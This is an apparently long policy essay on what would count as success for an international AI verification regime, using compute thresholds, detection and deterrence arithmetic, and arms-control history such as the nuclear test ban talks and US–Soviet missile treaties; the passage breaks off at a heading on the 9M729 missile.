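# What Would Count as Success for an International AI Verification Regime, and Which Remaining Risks It Could Tolerate

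## What a verification regime does and how its success can be measured

A verification regime is the set of declarations, monitoring, inspections and judgement procedures that the parties to an international agreement use to check that all of them are keeping it. Governments have built such regimes for nuclear tests, missiles, reactor fuel and chemical weapons. Researchers now propose them for artificial intelligence (AI), because a state may refuse to limit its AI development if it cannot tell whether its rivals are limiting theirs. As of early December 2026, no AI agreement with international verification appears to be in force, so any judgement about an AI regime rests on proposals, analogies with arms control and stated assumptions.

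Verification cannot provide total certainty, as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) conceded in its preface to Krass's *Verification: How Much Is Enough?* (1985). Even a regime that works as designed will miss some violations, and its rules will not cover every harm. Whether the remaining risk is tolerable depends on what the regime was meant to achieve.

### From rule to response

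*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties comply with an agreement. Monitoring is the part of verification that collects the information, through instruments or human inspectors. A full regime has five steps: a rule, a declaration, monitoring, a judgement of compliance and a response.

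Nuclear non-proliferation has all five. The rule commits all but ten states not to acquire nuclear weapons. Each state declares the amount and location of the nuclear material on its territory, and international inspectors compare those declarations with what they measure and film on site, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes. The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then judges whether a state is in breach. If it finds a breach, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions or take military action. The IAEA cannot punish anyone itself, as Wasil, Barnett, Gerovitch and colleagues (2024) note in their case study of the agency in *Governing dual-use technologies*.

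Each step can fail while the others work. Inspectors may measure a declared store accurately but miss an undeclared one elsewhere. Governments may also disagree about what the same evidence means. The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations reported excellent compliance with SALT, the US–Soviet strategic arms agreements of the 1970s, but the Reagan administration rejected SALT on the same evidence. Krass, writing for SIPRI, concluded that the political climate affects how governments interpret the evidence far more than the evidence affects the climate.

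Most AI proposals apply these steps to computing. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. For the most capable models, it uses thousands of AI chips (processors designed for this kind of arithmetic) for several months. The size of a run is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a run must be declared, monitored or forbidden. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold at 10^25 FLOP. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 10,000 chips would reach it in about 29 days.

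Computing appeals to designers of verification regimes because it is physical. Chips sit in buildings and draw power, while data and algorithms are easy to copy, and a single company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. But the amount of computing used is only loosely linked to danger. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call the size of a training run "sometimes a proxy for risk" and use it partly because better targets are hard to specify.

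Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper without formal peer review, break the monitoring task into four claims that a verifier has to check:

- The declared models and their outputs came about in the way the state says.
- Those models have the properties that the rules require.
- The state has accounted for all the computing in its known data centres.
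- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could serve for a violation.

A violator who wants to avoid discovery will choose the least guarded route. Suppose a regime catches 95% of violations in declared data centres and 30% of those in hidden ones. Against a competent violator, its detection probability (the chance that it notices a given violation within a stated time) is then 30%. Baker and colleagues add that even this rule of thumb can overstate a regime's effectiveness, since a state might combine small violations along several routes.

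### Detection, behaviour and danger

According to UNIDIR, verification works by detecting violations, deterring them, and letting compliant states demonstrate their compliance. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives the same list for AI, and Finkelstein's *Arms inspection* (1962) gave a very similar one. To measure success, it helps to regroup the list and add whether the world became any safer, which the list omits.

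The success of a verification regime can be measured at three levels. The first is detection, which covers what share of violations the regime detects, how quickly, and how often it wrongly accuses innocent parties. The second is behaviour, meaning whether the regime deters governments tempted to cheat and reassures compliant ones enough that they keep complying. The third is danger, meaning whether the harm that motivated the agreement has become less likely or less severe. The evidence is weaker at each successive level. Engineers can test detection by staging mock violations, but measuring deterrence requires knowing what a government would have done without the regime. For catastrophic AI risks, even the size of the initial danger is disputed.

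New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, shows that detecting a violation does not always bring compliance. In January 2023 the US State Department reported to Congress that Russia was not complying. Russia had refused to reschedule inspections after a pandemic pause and had not met the Americans in the treaty's joint commission since October 2021. The violation was easy to detect because it consisted largely of keeping inspectors out. A month later Russia suspended its participation. The failure was partial, because both countries said they would still respect the limits on warheads and delivery systems. But Wasil and colleagues note that without inspections it became harder to confirm that they did.

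SALT illustrates why compliance with a treaty doesn't necessarily reduce danger. Three US administrations were satisfied with Soviet compliance, and in SIPRI's book Krass judges the SALT treaties "more than adequately verifiable". But he also cites them as examples of treaties made up of easily verified provisions, and warns that such treaties are not guaranteed to slow the arms race or reduce suspicion. He is arguing about treaty design and did not measure how the arms race would have gone without SALT. His warning is still relevant to AI because much of the appeal of FLOP as a measure is that inspectors can count it.

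### How large, how likely, how soon

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States has in the past deemed a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. This standard covers the three things any standard must settle: how large a violation the regime must catch, with what probability, and how soon.

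A "militarily significant" violation is one large enough to defeat the purpose of the agreement, unlike a late form or a miscounted crate. "Confident" refers to probability but does not specify a number. "In time to respond" means timely warning, with detection early enough for the other parties to act before the violator secures its gain. How early depends on breakout time, the time a state would need to reach the forbidden result after deciding to break the rules. Krass thought only this standard could keep a verification system workable, because a system that treats all violations as equally important will not survive the disputes it provokes.

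The three answers depend on each other. A detection probability is only meaningful for a stated period. If monitors have an independent 10% chance of noticing a violation each month, they have a 27% chance of catching it within three months and a 72% chance within a year. The size of the violation matters as much. Baker and colleagues consider only activity on thousands of high-end chips over multiple months, and say that checking smaller uses would require more precise and more intrusive methods, perhaps even for consumer hardware. UNIDIR ties the required certainty to how dangerous non-compliance would be, which is sensible but leaves negotiators to choose the number.

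### What is left over

Residual risk comes in four kinds, and they call for different remedies.

A verification regime fails most obviously when it misses a violation. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while it was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no formal inspections, and the world learned of the programme from defectors.

A regime can also detect a violation that nobody responds to adequately, and better sensors cannot fix that. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the convention against them and failed to comply with inspections. Wasil and colleagues report that some of its rights under the convention were suspended as a result. Writing on AI has tended to leave the question of how to respond for later. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement mechanisms, ends its analysis at detection and does not specify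 what response would deter violations.

Harm could still occur even if every state complies, because the rules do not cover every danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews work showing that models well below governance thresholds can pose significant safety risks, and that developers can now build strong reasoning models with a fraction of the computing their predecessors needed. Lowering the threshold would cover more of these models but would also disrupt ordinary academic and commercial work. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that states may agree to limit AI development for different reasons, including loss of control over AI systems, engineered pandemics, military instability and unemployment. The same regime could therefore succeed by one signatory's standards and fail by another's.

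Verification can also do harm. Baker and colleagues warn that without restraint it could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power in whoever does the checking. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even the location or capacity of a data centre may reveal strategic secrets. Inspections can also give false comfort. A violator may use clean inspection reports to claim a good record, and The Foreign Service Journal (2009) carried a warning against "feel-good verification", meaning inspections that have almost no chance of finding anything but persuade observers that the problem is solved. More monitoring reduces the number of missed violations but may well increase these harms, so it does not necessarily lower the total residual risk.

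### When cheating does not pay

Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection may not deter a potential violator unless it also fears that the consequences will outweigh the gains. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly distinguishes AI verification, which provides information about other parties, from enforcement, which changes what they stand to gain or lose.

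Take complying as the baseline, with a value of zero. Cheating brings a gain G if no one answers it, and a loss L if the other parties both detect it and respond. Let p be the detection probability and q the chance that a response follows detection. The violator then suffers the loss with probability p × q and enjoys the gain the rest of the time, so the expected value of cheating is

(1 − p × q) × G − p × q × L.

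This is negative, and cheating does not pay, when

p × q > G / (G + L).

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same threshold for a state facing an arms control inspectorate, but in its model punishment follows every detection, so q equals 1.

Suppose the gain from a violation is 1 and the loss from a response is 3. To deter the violation, the detection probability p multiplied by the probability q that a response follows detection has to exceed 0.25. If a response follows only half of all detections, the monitors must catch at least half of all violations, which is demanding but conceivable. If the gain rises to 10 while the loss stays at 3, the product has to exceed 0.77. With q still at 0.5, p would have to be above 1.5, which is impossible for a probability. The parties could make a response more certain, or raise the loss to 30, which brings the threshold back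 to 0.25. They could also write the agreement so that a single violation gains less.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause the development of the most advanced AI. In its example, a country that complies receives 2.5, one that secretly advances without being caught in time receives 3.2, and one that is caught falls back to 1.0. Cheating gains a country 0.7 if it succeeds and loses it 1.5 if it is caught, so complying is better on average when the chance of being caught in time is above about 32%, the threshold Gan reports. A regime that would miss two violations in three can therefore still deter cheating, but Gan notes that at the threshold an attempted breakout would succeed 68% of the time.

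Deterrence and protection are therefore separate requirements. If the parties wanted an attempt to succeed no more than 10% of the time, Gan's formula would require about six times as much monitoring as deterrence does, and more than three times what either country in his example would be willing to pay for. These results depend on payoffs he assumed, and he says the values he gives to national survival and strategic control are not based on evidence.

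The first limit of the condition is that it needs values for G and L, which outsiders have to guess. A government that expects advanced AI to bring lasting dominance may set G so high that no plausible penalty would deter it. Deterrence also depends on the violator's own estimates of p and q, which may be higher or lower than the true values. UNIDIR considers uncertainty helpful to inspectors, since a violator can never be sure of staying hidden.

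The condition also assumes a rational and unified state. A ministry or a company might break the rules without its government's knowledge. Some leaders may be willing to accept the consequences of a violation, and UNIDIR accepts that verification can do little to deter them. A treaty also cannot simply set q, because the injured party must find it worthwhile to respond after the violation has happened. In Gan's example, restarting development is worth 1.0 to the compliant country and waiting is worth 0.6, so its threat to restart is credible. If the response were more burdensome or dangerous, waiting could become the better option.

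### The cost of false alarms

A false alarm is a finding that points to a violation where there is none. If one site in 100 is breaking the rules, a monitoring system that flags a violating site 90% of the time and an innocent site 5% of the time will raise, on average, 0.9 alarms about the violator and 4.95 about the 99 innocent sites. Only about 15% of those roughly six alarms are real. Because violations are rare, most of the alarms are false even though the detector seems accurate.

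Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a study of how to recognise training runs from electricity use, sets its alarm threshold so that 1% of simulated sites without such a run trigger it. In the example above, a 1% rate would leave about two alarms, nearly half of them real, if detection stayed at 90%. Detection would generally fall, however, because a stricter threshold misses more violations. A working verifier would also have to set the threshold from real data, and power use at compliant sites may differ from the simulation.

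False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they make compliance less rewarding. Avenhaus includes this effect in a second version of his model. Suppose a compliant state loses 2 when falsely accused, which happens in one check in five. If a state gains 1 from undetected cheating and loses 3 when caught, the detection probability needed to deter cheating rises from 0.25 to 0.35. Inspectors who expect everyone to comply are also tempted to stop checking, since they would gain nothing from it and would still bear the harm of false alarms. Once they stop, states have a reason to cheat again. Avenhaus proposes that the inspectorate commit publicly and in advance to a false-alarm rate just high enough that the matching detection probability removes that reason.

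## The nuclear test ban: how many inspections were enough

Negotiators of a nuclear test ban had to account for false alarms from earthquakes. An underground explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, while in an earthquake two masses of rock slide past each other, so explosions tend to produce stronger compressional waves relative to their shear waves. Seismologists can usually tell the two apart when many stations record a large event. A small event may reach only a few stations clearly, and an earthquake can then look like an explosion. In early 1963, US officials expected seismometers to detect 40 to 60 events a year in the Soviet Union that analysts could not identify. Any of them might be a secret test, and for many the only way to find out was to visit the site.

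The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), this moratorium held for nearly three years despite domestic pressure to resume testing and technical doubts about verification. Some in Washington worried that the Soviets were already testing in secret. The Soviet Union announced in a broadcast on 30 August 1961 that it was testing again, so better seismology would not have saved the moratorium.

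### Three inspections or seven

The dispute over numbers began in August 1960, when the Soviet Union proposed three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted 20, according to a chronology in TIME. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts that Soviet Premier Nikita Khrushchev often said more than three would amount to spying. The Soviet government also refused to put the worldwide detection system under a single administrator and wanted a veto over inspections. In November 1961 it withdrew its offer of three inspections.

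Khrushchev renewed it after the Cuban missile crisis. In December 1962 he accepted what he took to be an offer of two to four inspections a year from Arthur Dean, the chief US negotiator. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten, well below the 12 to 20 Washington had been demanding. Dean pointed out that no interpreter had been present at the conversations. Khrushchev answered that he considered inspection unnecessary and had conceded two or three only to get an agreement. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, and the Soviet Union would not go above three.

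The two governments also discussed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", on Soviet soil. Khrushchev suggested three locations. Kennedy objected that all three lay outside the areas with the most earthquakes. He wrote that stations there would help to detect events, but he doubted that they would help as much to show that a suspicious event was an earthquake. Detecting more events without getting better at identifying them can make the problem worse, because it leaves more suspicious events to explain.

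US officials did not expect seven inspections to catch every test. William Foster, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought six would be enough. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963) reproduces CIA director John McCone's record of his conversation with Foster that February. Foster expected intelligence to explain perhaps half of the 40 or 50 unidentified events. He accepted that the Soviets could probably hide one small test, or a few, but thought they could not hide a meaningful series. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963) records a White House meeting twelve days later, where Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that six inspections, or eight to ten, gave a high enough probability of ruling out a significant test.

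A rough calculation shows why the distinction between one test and a series mattered so much. Suppose intelligence leaves 25 events unexplained in a year and inspectors choose among them at random. McCone recorded that turning one new device into even a limited weapon needed six to eight tests, so assume a series of six. The chance of catching at least one of the six is then as follows.

| Inspections a year | One secret test | Six secret tests | Six secret tests, if inspectors at the right site find proof half the time |
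|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 58% | 32% |
| 7 | 28% | 90% | 61% |
| 10 | 40% | 97% | 75% |

Increasing the number of inspections from three to seven makes a series of tests much riskier for the violator, but a single test would still escape detection 72% of the time. In the earlier example where cheating gains 1 and costs 3, a detection probability above 25% was enough for deterrence if a response was certain. Three inspections would give a probability above 25% for a series but not for a single test. Real inspectors would do better than chance by visiting the most suspicious events first. They might also fail at the right site, and at the White House meeting General Maxwell Taylor questioned whether they would find the spot and reach a conclusion. Seven inspections that succeed half the time do about as well as three that never fail, so inspection procedures, which the two sides also had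 not settled, mattered as much as the number of inspections.

McCone was unconvinced. He believed that with careful planning the Soviets could run a series of tests in several places without being caught, and learn something useful. He also warned that France and China would continue their weapons programmes outside the treaty, an objection that no number of inspections in the Soviet Union could have met.

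The gap narrowed further before the talks failed. In April 1963 a press report in Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put a new Western plan at slightly more than four inspections a year on average, though US officials said that no specific number had come up at the latest meeting with Khrushchev. On 15 July Khrushchev told the American and British envoys in Moscow that he would permit no inspections at all. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the envoys said they would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections. With underground tests allowed, the three governments no longer had to agree on how many secret ones to tolerate. They signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, and the US Senate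 approved it by 80 votes to 19.

### Who decides what is adequate

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay that applies this history to AI, calls the figures of three and seven inspections political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. He draws on *The politics of verification* (Gallagher, 1999), a study of the test ban negotiations from the Eisenhower to the Clinton administration. On Daley's reading of Gallagher, technical evidence limits the range of reasonable positions, because instruments have detection limits, evasion takes resources, and researchers can measure how often a system raises false alarms. Within that range, political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. In 1963 the evidence could show that a system without inspections would leave dozens of events unexplained each year, but not whether a 58% chance of catching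 a series of tests was enough or the treaty needed 90%.

The argument over muffled explosions followed this pattern. A tester can weaken the seismic signal of an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but its usefulness to a violator depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a comprehensive ban chose the assumptions most favourable to the violator and treated any remaining possibility of evasion as disqualifying. Supporters stressed how hard the evasion would be and what would follow if it failed. Both camps made technical claims, but their standards for adequate verification did not follow from those claims.

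SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a chapter of Krass's 1985 book, similarly calls adequacy "essentially political or subjective" and predicts that groups with different interests will interpret it very differently. Van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* examines the US–Soviet talks of 1982 to 1990 on verifying two earlier limits on underground explosions. It concludes that the talks showed how people can misuse technical arguments to promote a political agenda, in this case continued testing. Parts of the US government had a similar interest in testing in the early 1960s. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Department of Defense had argued for a return to testing before the Soviet Union broke the moratorium. In August 1963, the month the treaty was signed, the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing a series of higher-yield underground tests.

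Foster's standard was political, but it had a reason behind it. A violator needs several tests to gain much, so the system should make it risky to conduct several. Opponents who insist on catching every test should have to explain what a violator would gain from just one. McCone tried to meet that burden by arguing that a hidden series of tests was feasible and useful. Foster's reasoning, which ties how certain detection must be to how much a violator would gain, later entered the official US standards for missile treaties.

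### From one kiloton to 500 tonnes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including those underground. Its negotiators could build on shared technical work that their predecessors in 1963 had lacked. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body of seismologists and other specialists, had spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the treaty's verification system. Daley cites the group as evidence that joint testing can come before political agreement, though he notes that the group worked slowly and within an established system of arms control.

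The negotiators designed the monitoring network to detect an explosion of about one kiloton (equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT) if the tester did not try to hide it. The network can now detect explosions of about 500 tonnes, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026). Near known test sites, where records of past explosions provide a pattern to match, it might detect explosions of a few tonnes or less, two experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated in 2020. It has detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea has declared. The CTBTO runs the network, which in early 2026 had 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. They monitor seismic waves and sound in the air and oceans, and sample the air for radioactive material.

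The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, by 51 votes to 48. The arguments resembled those of 1963. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, supporters argue that only very small tests could go unnoticed, and that these could not upset the strategic balance. Opponents think there are many ways to cheat, and fear that secret tests by other states could leave the United States seriously behind.

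In 2002 the US National Academies compared the worst cases with and without a test ban treaty, and judged that a world without the ban posed a much larger threat to US security than any secret testing the network might miss. Their 2012 report, as summarised in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), found that explosions below 100 tons could help with safety tests and simple low-yield devices, while those between 100 tons and one kiloton could help a state improve its weapon designs. Tests can therefore have military value well below 500 tonnes, the yield at which the network is reliable worldwide, which weakens the claim that every undetectable test is unimportant. The 2002 comparison still suggests that stopping all the larger tests is worth more than the advantage a state could gain from these small ones.

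### The alleged Chinese test

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and muffling it. A US official later placed the explosion at Lop Nur, China's former test site. Liang calls this the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. China called the claim groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

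Floyd replied the same day that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the date of the alleged test. On 17 February he said that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart and far below the 500-tonne level, but that nobody could establish their cause with confidence from this data alone. According to the Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, US official Christopher Yeaw insisted that there was "very little possibility" of anything but an explosion. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the claim. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images from March 2020 with images taken three days after the alleged test and saw no significant change in the tunnel area they examined, but China could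 have tested elsewhere on the site or left no visible trace. In October 2026 the allegation still had no independent confirmation, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

The treaty provides for sending inspectors in such cases, but not until it enters into force. That requires ratification by 44 states, and nine of them have not ratified, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Floyd told Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, an interview for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed an inspection in Namibia in late 2026.

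Even without inspectors, the network makes large tests very hard to hide and gives other governments data that do not come from the accuser. Russia has continued to send data from the stations on its territory since it withdrew its ratification. But the network cannot establish whether a state accused of a very small test is guilty, and that uncertainty is itself dangerous. In October 2025, President Trump said that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno cited that announcement immediately before he accused China.

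Part of the difficulty is the rule itself, because a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small, will always forbid some that no instrument can reliably identify. The Arms Control Association proposes voluntary measures at the former test sites to show that no state is breaking the ban there. Rodgers and Bermudez favour reciprocal visits but suggest a fallback for a US administration determined to test: an agreement to permit and monitor very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons. Such an agreement would bring the rule closer to what the network can check, but by the Academies' categories it would also legalise tests that could improve weapon designs.

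### Whether more certainty was worth the wait

The United States insisted on more inspections in 1963, and the Senate rejected a comprehensive test ban in 1999. The results of the 1963 refusal are easier to judge. Foster thought that under a ban with six inspections, the Soviet Union might be able to carry out one or a few small tests undetected. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, adopted instead, let both sides test underground without limit. Nuclear-armed states have carried out more than 2,000 test explosions, most of them underground, and the United States did not stop until 1992. If the aim was to slow the development of nuclear weapons, a few hidden tests would have been a much smaller failure than decades of open ones. The limited treaty did end atmospheric testing by its parties, which reduced radioactive fallout, but it did not require them to give up the comprehensive ban.

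Accepting three inspections might still not have won Washington a comprehensive ban. Khrushchev withdrew his offer in July, and the US envoy, Averell Harriman, suspected that Khrushchev mainly wanted a treaty that would isolate China. Kennedy also had to satisfy a Congress concerned about inspections. McCone's worry about relative advantage has some merit, since a ban that only one side obeyed could have been worse for that side than testing by both. But the Soviets would have had to hide a useful series of tests to gain that advantage, and even three inspections would have made that a considerable risk.

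The second refusal did more direct harm. US senators rejected the 1996 treaty partly because they doubted that anyone could verify it, and their vote helped keep its strongest means of verification, on-site inspection, out of use. US ratification alone would not have brought the treaty into force, because China and others would also have had to ratify it. But the United States now accuses China of a test so small that only an inspection might settle the matter, and it has no right to request one.

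## US–Soviet missile treaties: detecting cheating that matters

William Foster argued in 1963 that the United States could tolerate one or two hidden nuclear tests if it was likely to catch a series. The United States later judged its missile treaties with the Soviet Union by similar reasoning. These treaties limited objects that are hard to hide, since a long-range missile needs a factory, a launcher and a trained crew. Neither country admitted the other's inspectors under these treaties until the late 1980s. Each relied on "national technical means", which are the satellites, radars and listening posts a state uses to monitor another from outside.

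### From "adequate" to "effective"

The Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that experts in the 1970s spoke of the "adequacy" of verification and graded it in five levels of confidence, from high to very low. They avoided "verifiability" because it suggested a certainty that nobody could reach. As in the test ban talks, how much confidence was adequate remained a political choice. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, the Carter administration conceded that some cheating under the planned SALT II treaty might go undetected. It maintained that any violation large enough to change the nuclear balance would be discovered in time for the United States to respond, for instance by building more weapons or leaving the treaty.

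By April 1979 the United States had lost two listening posts in Iran. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told reporters it would take about a year to regain the ability "to verify adequately", according to The New York Times. He did not consider the gap decisive, partly because the Soviets would need a "period of years" to complete work that might violate the treaty.

In a paper for a mock Senate hearing, published in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman put numbers on this argument. A new missile passes through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and US sensors could observe every stage except research. If the chance of detection at each of the other four stages were only 50%, a secret programme would have a 0.5^4, or about 6%, chance of escaping detection. A major weapon also took at least ten years to develop and deploy. But multiplying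 the chances is valid only if they are independent, and a state that had learned to hide its tests might hide its production in the same way. A state that simply built more of an existing missile could also skip development and testing, leaving only two stages to hide and a 25% chance of escape.

The Reagan administration preferred the word "effective". The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The New START Treaty* (2010) quotes the definition that Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, gave the committee in 1988. Nitze said that if the Soviets broke the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States wanted to find out "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". Despite the new label, this definition is similar to the Carter standard, although Nitze said explicitly what the response had to achieve.

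His definition has four parts, and a regime can satisfy some of them while failing others:

- **Significance** depends on the forces of both sides. A hundred extra warheads matter less to a country whose own weapons would survive an attack.
- **Time** has to cover the response as well as the detection. Suppose a violation takes 24 months to pay off and monitors notice it after nine. A response that takes 12 months comes early enough, but one that takes 18 comes too late.
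- **Response** requires both the means to act and a government willing to use them.
- **Denial of benefit** is the most demanding part. Sanctions may make cheating unprofitable and so help to deter it, but they can leave the violator in possession of the weapon.

The committee noted in 2010 that this definition leaves out deterrence, which it considered the best result verification can achieve. Nitze had included deterrence in a December 1987 speech, a few weeks before this definition. The speech appears in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988).

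### Why a few extra missiles were tolerable

In the same speech Nitze admitted that nobody could guarantee that the Soviet Union would not hide a missile. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, offered any hope of such a guarantee, and the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right on American soil. But he argued that the Soviets could not keep up a militarily significant force without testing the missiles, training troops to operate them and maintaining bases for them, and that the United States would be able to notice any of these activities.

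Robert Gates, defense secretary in 2010, made a similar case for New START. He wrote to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that extra Russian warheads would have "little or no effect" on the US ability to retaliate, because American submarines at sea would survive no matter how many warheads Russia had. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the United States could also respond by loading hundreds of nuclear weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks.

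A larger violation is also easier to find. New START allowed up to ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons, and inspectors at a missile base could choose one missile and count its warheads. Suppose Russia had 400 missiles and inspectors chose among them at random. If four missiles carried three extra warheads each, Russia would have 12 extra warheads, compared with a treaty limit of 1,550. Ten inspections would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one of those missiles, and 30 inspections over three years would have about a 26% chance. If 40 missiles carried three extra warheads each, Russia would have 120 extra warheads, and the chances would rise to about 65% and 96%.

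Finding extra warheads on a missile did not always prove a violation, however. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, so a missile carrying more than that number was a violation. New START limited only the total number of warheads. DeSutter, formerly the State Department's senior verification official, objected in *Verification and the New START Treaty* (2010) that an unexpected count on one missile now revealed nothing about the others. The new rule gave both militaries more flexibility but made inspection results harder to interpret.

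This tolerance for small violations depends on how many warheads the treaty allows. Twelve extra warheads matter little under a limit of 1,550 per side, but they would matter a great deal under a limit of 50. The same standard could work for an AI agreement only if a small violation gave the violator little advantage.

### What inspectors added

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It was the first treaty to allow each country's inspectors on the other's soil, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007). Inspectors could count the declared missiles, watch their destruction, return to former bases at short notice and monitor the plant that had assembled the SS-20, the Soviet missile that had prompted the negotiations.

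A total ban is simpler to check than a limit, because a single banned missile is a violation, whereas under a limit the verifier has to know the total. Nitze therefore expected START to need inspections of suspect sites and more monitoring of factories. START required the two sides to exchange telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. Each side could ask the other to leave bombers or mobile launchers in the open for six hours so satellites could count them.

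American monitors stayed at Votkinsk, a Russian missile plant, for more than 20 years, where they had to distinguish banned INF missiles from stages of permitted intercontinental ones. Inspections also corrected American mistakes. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee found that some earlier estimates of Soviet weapons production had been too high. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded US nuclear forces, told the committee that without a treaty the military would have to guess at Russia's forces and might build too few weapons or too many.

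Inspectors could not settle every question about compliance. In February 1988 the New York City Tribune reported, citing unnamed sources, that Pentagon leaders had asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower his estimate of the SS-20 force. The Soviets had declared 650 missiles, and if they had more, inspections of declared sites might never find the hidden ones. In 1992 Gates, then director of central intelligence, testified that his agencies would have difficulty counting Russian warheads and non-deployed mobile missiles under START. START went ahead despite those gaps. According to the Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, Gerard Smith, who negotiated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, said he would choose national technical means over inspectors if he could have only one, because inspections could raise ambiguities of their own.

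### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty prohibited nationwide missile defences. Large radars can support such a defence, so the treaty required new early-warning radars to stand at the edge of a country's territory and face outward. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, that faced inward. It was 30 storeys high, and the United States found it easily.

Soviet officials told the Americans that the radar tracked objects in space. But documents published by the National Security Archive show that Vitaly Katayev, an official in the Communist Party's defence department, conceded in an internal note of December 1986 that the radar contradicted the treaty. The U.S. government (August 1988) called the violation "very serious" because such radars take years to build and are essential to a nationwide missile defence. Waiting to respond until the Soviets had built the rest of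 a defence would have used up the warning time.

Washington then declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was gone, and hinted that it might declare a material breach, which would give it legal grounds to abandon the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The Soviets halted construction that October but offered only partial remedies. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records their proposal to dismantle the transmitter antenna but keep the building. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev promised in September 1989 to remove the station unconditionally, and a month later Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze publicly admitted the violation. Dismantling began around May 1990, the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported, more than three years after Katayev's note.

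The response denied the Soviets the benefit of the violation, but that benefit was probably small. According to Arms Control Wonk (2019), Shevardnadze told US Secretary of State James Baker that the station was an early-warning radar and that the Soviets had chosen its site for convenience and to save money. Gorbachev would have lost a strategic arms treaty he wanted if he had kept the radar. He was also changing Soviet foreign policy more broadly, so the case is weak evidence that pressure alone would have worked on his predecessors.

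### The 9M729 missile

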